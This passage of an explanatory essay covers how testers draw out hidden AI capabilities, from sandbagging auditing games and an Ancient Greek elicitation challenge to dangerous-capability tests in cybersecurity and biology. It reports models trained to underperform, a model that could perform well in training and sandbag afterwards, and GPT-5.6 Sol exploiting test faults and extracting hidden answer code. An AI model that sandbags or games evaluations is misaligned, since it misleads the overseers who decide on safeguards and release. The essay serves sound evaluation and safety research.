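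Prompting caused much of the blue team's difficulty. The team expected sandbagging models to improve more than harmless ones when it changed the prompt, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar, even when given irrelevant text such as Bible verses. One harmless model was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. It looked like a bigger model, so the blue team expected more from it and took its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging. People who look for hidden ability in a model that has failed on an open problem could make the same error.

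In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of a task raised its score at least to the level it reached with the password, and the team identified Cedar. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

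The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the formula above would give an R of about 270%. Either the demonstration taught Oak something new, or even the unlocked model was performing below its ability. The score with the password is therefore also a lower bound on Oak's ability, but it is more informative than the default score.

Harmless models also sometimes improved after fine-tuning, by 10 points in one case, which makes sandbagging harder to detect than to remove. A tester who only wants to know what the model can do doesn't need to know why the score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training before they rely on a test.

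The demonstration has to come from the right task, though. Training Oak on tasks where it wasn't sandbagging did not raise its hacking score. Training models to stop refusing requests also failed, although it had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model or examine its internal activity. They have to rely on prompting and reading transcripts, the methods that did worst in the game.

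### The Ancient Greek challenge

In April 2026, Daniel Filan issued a public challenge based on a failure that had occurred naturally and looked much easier to fix. He was learning Ancient Greek with Claude Opus 4.6 and noticed that it made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an early chapter of his textbook. In *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, he invited people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer out of the model. He later offered $100 and a textbook as a prize.

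Opus 4.6's mistakes were in the accents, which can change depending on the next word. For example, "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός by itself, but the accent on its last vowel flips in "Greek word", Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος. The model made some of these changes and missed others.

Filan had good evidence that the model could apply the rules. According to his *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, when he translated the passage into English and had Opus 4.6 translate it back, it got all the accents right. It could also correct the exercise if he kept asking it about the mistakes, but he had to know what they were, so his prompts amounted to hints.

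He received just over 20 entries, and none of those using Opus 4.6 succeeded. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the password-locked models, spent about $100 on a scaffold that also failed. Most entrants asked the model to check its work or generated many answers and had it choose the best. Filan's impression was that these attempts did worse on average than giving the model the exercise with extended thinking on.

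Repeated attempts couldn't help because the model never produced the correct accents on some words. Asking it to check its work didn't help either, because it almost never checked the accents. One participant eventually got a correct answer from Opus 4.6 by stressing how many tokens it could use and how strict the grader was, but only after Filan had told them the solution.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released slightly over a week after the challenge began, solved the exercise in one attempt when it was set to reason before answering. It had failed when Filan first tried it with that setting off by mistake. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a slightly reformatted version. Filan guessed that Opus 4.7 might split Greek text into tokens more conveniently, but a reader compared the two models and found almost no difference in the Greek, according to a comment on the *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation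 challenge*.

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had both learned the accent rules, but Opus 4.7 was better at using them without being told to. Someone who had seen only the exercise would probably have concluded that only Opus 4.7 had learned them. A new model's success on an open problem could likewise come from better use of knowledge that older models also had.

Filan thinks that translating the passage into English and back would probably have worked, but nobody tried it. So the challenge shows that about 20 people failed to find the right prompt for a beginner's exercise, not that no prompt would have worked. They also had no way to tell whether an answer was right. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in methods that try to draw out correct answers without an answer key. When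 a prompt said that somebody agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, some methods became worse at picking the correct one. Open problems with a Lean statement avoid the difficulty of judging answers because Lean can check a proposed proof.

### How realistic is a planted lock?

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, Taylor and Bloom point out that a planted lock resembles an ordinary failure of elicitation in that the model does better under some circumstance, such as a change to its prompt. They consider this a flaw in their game, which was supposed to be about deliberate underperformance, but it is an advantage for studying the elicitation gap.

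But a planted lock is probably easier to remove, because researchers add it with light fine-tuning at the end of training and it depends on one simple condition. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether this matters by training tiny models on a toy task with the lock present from the start. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. They also note that their locked models make a poor attempt at the task, which reinforcement learning can build on. And because they trained the hidden skill specifically, it may be easier to elicit than a natural one, they add.

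*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines a more natural case, Chinese models that often give false answers about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer truthfully. Across ten answers per question, one model gave 26% of the relevant facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. No method removed all the false answers.

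The ranking of methods changed too. Getting a model to write the user's side of the conversation had worked well in earlier studies, including *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which trained models to keep a secret. But it made the censored models answer less honestly than they did by default. A prompting method's success against a planted block is therefore weak evidence that it will work against a natural one. Fine-tuning has worked well against both.

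The more realistic setup makes the extent of the hidden ability uncertain again, because Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from a different, uncensored model. Nobody knows how many of those facts the censored model ever learned, so 73% could be nearly everything it knows or well short of it.

A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own could differ more, because it might have to reason about when to underperform, which could give it away, but it might also resist attempts to train the behaviour out. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, from April 2026, tested models trained to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming, with a supervisor too weak to check their work fully. It reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together could reliably restore performance. According to the summary published by MATS, a research programme,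 neither method was reliable alone, and a model that could tell training from normal use could perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the tasks were short and single-step, so they are very different from a proof that takes days.

Password-locked models also cover only part of the elicitation gap. They test whether a method can recover what the right prompt would have revealed, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that these models may be a poor guide to what tools or further training could add. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the puzzle games because it kept its earlier reasoning, which a password would not have let it do.

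## Elicitation in tests for dangerous capabilities

When a tester fails to elicit a proof that a model could have found, mathematicians wait a little longer for a theorem. GPT-5.4 Pro's initial score of zero on open problems stood for only a few weeks. The same mistake is more serious in tests of whether a model could help someone take over a company's network or grow a dangerous virus. AI companies use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Weak elicitation lowers the model's score, which makes the model look safer than it is and counts in favour of release.

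### Why under-elicitation is the worse error here

Suppose a company regards a model as dangerous if its score on some test can reach a threshold T. A genuine score above T settles the matter. To show that the model is safe by this standard, a tester would have to establish that

max S(M, e) < T,

where the maximum runs over every method e that an attacker could afford. The tester has only measured S(M, e) for the few methods they tried.

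Chance makes this harder, because a model that succeeds only rarely can fail every attempt in a short test. To be 95% sure that a model breaks into a certain kind of network in fewer than 3% of attempts, a tester needs 99 runs with no successes, and those runs cover only one method.

Attackers may also have better methods than evaluators. METR wants evaluators to account for a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model, and for the users of a popular model, who will collectively try many approaches. Redwood Research describes handling this by testing a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model the developer is worried about. But it's hard to choose a stand-in that will remain dangerous enough, because better scaffolds and training methods may appear after release.

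Overestimating a model also causes problems, such as delays and unnecessary safeguards. In an example protocol for testing autonomous AI, METR (2024) recommends combining cautious thresholds with a fairly modest response to crossing them, such as pausing to build better tests. It also warns that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants.

OpenAI's decisions about two models show how the burden of proof works in practice. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below this level in April 2026 because the model had failed the relevant tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results were strong enough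 that it could not rule out the Critical level. Preliminary results were therefore enough to raise concern about Astra, while GPT-5.5's lower rating depended on its test failures reflecting a real lack of ability.

### What testers are supposed to do

Under METR's protocol, the compute budget for a task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If the 95% confidence interval for the model's score includes the threshold, evaluators should either repeat the tests until it doesn't, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. The basic check on elicitation is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score.

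When a run fails for a trivial reason, such as a refusal, the guidelines allow evaluators to fix the problem and run the task again, repair the run and continue from there, or count it as a success. The last option takes little effort, and if it is wrong, it overstates the model's ability, which is the safer error. Evaluators should also read every run that fell short of full marks and declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one.

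METR (2024) roughly measured how much a second team can add to a developer's own elicitation, using GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks for AI agents. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded about 5% of the time. OpenAI's post-training raised that to about 30%. METR's own improvements (better tools, different prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step) raised it to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

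METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But its staff still expected substantial room for improvement. They could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, and their tasks weren't dangerous. Abilities that matter for safety might be further from what OpenAI had already optimised, so more easy gains might remain.

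Company policies have adopted similar ideas. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and for taking into account the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer to cover the time between tests. Both companies have since revised these documents. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for the most serious risks. They must also guard against sandbagging and at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve.

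"State-of-the-art" elicitation is hard to define. Two simple settings greatly changed scores on ARC-AGI-3, while helper agents and a large library produced no measurable improvement on OEIS Open. A company could therefore use the most elaborate scaffold available and still overlook a setting that strongly affects the results.

### GPT-5.5 and its Pro setting

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same trained model as GPT-5.5, run with extra parallel test-time compute. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats the standard model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately in certain cases where it thinks the extra compute could affect the risks or the safeguards.

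In a multiple-choice test of the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, excluding refusals, while Pro scored above it at 81.67%. In a test of general biochemistry, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%. Pro's improvement over GPT-5.4 was about six times as large as GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.4 is an older model run without the Pro setting, so Pro's improvement combines the effects of the setting and the new training.

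Neither result changed what OpenAI did. It was already treating GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, the level below Critical, and the biochemistry gain was far below the 30% jump it had set in advance as the trigger for further investigation. The lead over the experts was also tiny. But if a release decision had depended on staying below the expert baseline, the proxy would have given the wrong result for a product that OpenAI was selling.

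The card also shows how much results depend on the number of attempts. In its own simulated networks, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. On a benchmark of web-application flaws, it reports the average success rate over three attempts, because consistency affects both the cost of an attack and the chance of avoiding detection. GPT-5.5 succeeded once in ten attempts when UK AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. A model with a true success rate of 10% would pass that test 81% of the time under OpenAI's 16-attempt rule. An attacker would have that 81% chance only if they could retry unnoticed, and would have a 10% chance if the first failure got them caught.

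UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these networks and 50 million on narrower tasks, and performance was still improving at both limits. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound. Using them to rule out the Critical level also requires judging that the model wouldn't reach that level with better elicitation.

OpenAI had some grounds for that judgement. It gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of test-time compute in research campaigns of several days against widely used, well-defended software. The model found credible flaws but never turned them into a complete attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was deciding which leads deserved more work. A skilled person could make those decisions, but the Critical level is defined by what a model can do without one. A scaffold might also be able to make them.

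### A network with no planted way in

A more recent test left less doubt about the models that succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a simulated company network that the institute considers its hardest. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) recounts that the institute spent five months building the network with a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

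| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate is above about 74%, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence of what the model can do under the test's conditions, which differed from those of a real attack in several ways.

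The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals would hide what the models can do, and an attacker might get around the safeguards or steal the model. But the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

Two other conditions made the task easier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start through extra access. A real company might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. The extra access is harder to dismiss as a small flaw, because gaining a first foothold can be a large part of an attack. Rerunning the same models with the error fixed would show how much it mattered.

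Help from these setup errors makes a success weaker evidence that the model could have succeeded by itself, but it makes a failure stronger evidence that the model couldn't. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same help and still never succeeded, it was probably well short of solving the network without it, at least with the scaffold and budget it was given.

Under the $300 limit of FrontierMath Erdős, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successful runs would have ended early. Under a $100 limit, so would at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's, though a model that knew about the limit might have worked faster. The cheapest run cost only $50. A tester with a small budget and a few attempts could therefore have reported anything from complete failure to complete success.

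The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors also appears outside this network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the tasks labelled easy, 15% of the medium tasks and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any tasks in the hardest category, above hard.

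GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy tasks than on the hard ones. METR's guidelines list this pattern as a warning sign, because a low score on fairly easy tasks may mean that something is wrong with the elicitation. Another possible explanation is that the difficulty labels don't match what is difficult for a model, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. But someone should read GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts at the easy tasks before treating 14% as the limit of its ability.

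### Does the gap in mathematics carry over?

Models also give up in other fields. METR's list of trivial failures includes models that refuse a task because they wrongly believe they lack some ability. In the AES runs, which were a kind of security research, Claude at first wouldn't look for difficult attacks. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's higher pass rate on its simulated networks to persistence, which many of the mathematical prompts tried to encourage.

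Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the British institute's estimates of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Those estimates assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When the institute later allowed GPT-5.5 forty times as many on its simulated networks, performance still didn't level off, so the published estimates probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents and found cases where the choice of scaffold mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

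The mathematical successes, however, are a selected sample. A safety tester who took the famous proofs as typical would greatly overestimate how much an extra prompt or a larger budget helps.

Extra attempts are unusually useful in mathematics, because Lean can find one correct proof among a thousand attempts. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that the same may not be true where answers are harder to check. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that depend more on judgement. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A thousand more attempts might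 produce a useful design, but someone would have to read them all to find it.

METR's scaffold experiments are also evidence against a large elicitation gap. METR's own improvements to GPT-4 added 8 points, while replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the same agent added roughly three times as much. In that period, a tester would have learned more about future danger by waiting for the next model than by improving the scaffold for the old one.

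Critics have argued that METR's scaffolds are too weak. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress came from commercial agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR's standard measurements leave out. METR (2026) had already compared these agents with its own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in about half (50.7%) of resampled datasets, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

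This is a good answer for software tasks, and Opus 4.5 is one of the models the critics had in mind, but the answer is weaker for other tasks. Developers put a lot of effort into making their models good at programming, so a scaffold may add little. They put much less into making models good at attacking an industrial control system, and they train the models to refuse many such requests. The METR researcher also thought that discouraging the agents from giving up early could have helped somewhat, even on the software tasks.

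The lesson from mathematics probably applies better when an attacker can easily recognise success and can fail without serious consequences. In cybersecurity both are often true. A model can tell whether it has gained control of a computer, and it can practise on a copy of the software where nobody will notice its mistakes. A score of zero from a handful of attempts should therefore worry us more in cybersecurity than in any other field.

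Biology differs from mathematics because experiments cost money and take time and, as OpenAI notes in its system card, errors build up from step to step. An attacker can't grow a thousand candidate viruses as easily as OpenAI can generate a thousand candidate proofs. The Pro results suggest that better elicitation can still improve a model's written advice, but a higher score on a questionnaire doesn't translate directly into success in a laboratory.

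### What could make the tests more reliable

The easiest improvement is to report the score at every level of effort instead of a single number. METR did this without extra runs by going back over its transcripts and counting every run that hadn't finished within a given number of tokens as a failure. If the score is still rising at the highest level of effort, readers know the test stopped too soon.

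A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help in that scaffold. In the poem experiment, the agents stopped improving because they had stopped trying. A curve that stays at zero, like GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy, shows almost nothing about how close the model came to succeeding. Partial scores can help. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and the AI Security Institute also reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

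Safety margins deal with the problem more directly, by treating the model as somewhat more capable than its score indicates. METR's 2024 protocol provides a way to estimate how large a margin would have to be. It sorts tasks into seven levels, with tasks at each level about four times as long as those at the level below, and adds up the model's success rates at each level to get a number L. The model's "horizon", roughly the length of task it can handle, is then 4^L minutes.

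If better elicitation added 8 points at every level, L would rise by 0.56 and the horizon would grow by a factor of 4^0.56, or about 2.2. A model measured at 40 minutes would reach 87 minutes. METR considered a catastrophe unlikely for models measured below one hour, so the 8-point gain would move this model past that threshold. A gain of 26 points, the size of OpenAI's post-training effect, would multiply the horizon by about 12. Real gains would vary more across levels, because a model can't improve at a level where it already solves everything.

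Nobody knows the right margin in advance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated its trend six months ahead but said it couldn't rule out a sudden break. Even if a trend holds, its rate is uncertain. The British institute first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could handle doubled every 8 months, then three months later revised this to 4.7 months. Over six months, the first figure implies growth of 68% and the second 142%. On a test like Zero Energy, where one model always fails and the next always succeeds, there's no gradual score to add a margin to. A margin large enough to cover such jumps would also restrict many models that pose no danger.

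Fine-tuning has the best experimental record of the elicitation methods, both in METR's GPT-4 tests and in experiments where researchers deliberately locked a model's abilities. It can remove refusals, teach a model to use its tools, and make it persist with a task. METR therefore treats basic fine-tuning as a minimum. But testers need access to fine-tune the model, and for dangerous subjects they may also need experts to demonstrate the harmful tasks. The resulting model is more dangerous than the original, so the company has to guard it at least as carefully.

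If training teaches the model something new, as it may have done with Oak, the score overstates what an attacker could get from prompts alone. But if attackers could do the same training, that score is the relevant one, so the objection applies only to models whose weights are well protected.

Outside testers have less reason to want a low score. CAISI (the US government's testing centre) and the British institute both received versions of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the biological abilities of early versions from 2 to 9 April, about two weeks before release. The model still refused so often on one test that the results were hard to interpret. A week isn't long to find and fix problems like this, and companies are reluctant to delay a release to allow more time.

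Independence is also limited in practice. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR's main measurement depended heavily on how it counted cheating, because the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes overstates the skill being tested, but counting them as failures may understate it, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly.

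METR had unusually close access for another study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Testers also rely on what companies tell them. For example, METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation.

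Retesting after release catches improvements nobody thought of beforehand, and it would be the natural way to carry out METR's suggestion that a second team try to beat the first. Once the tests exist, they are cheap to repeat, but interpreting differences between the results is harder. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months of building work.

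A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3 when the British institute tested it, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two versions of equal ability would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The later version also completed an industrial control network that no earlier model had passed, which is better evidence that something had changed. But because the model was newer, we can't tell from this comparison how much the original version could have gained from better elicitation.

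The larger weakness of retesting is that it comes late. If a second team discovers six months after release that a better scaffold makes a model dangerous, attackers may have discovered it too. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded.
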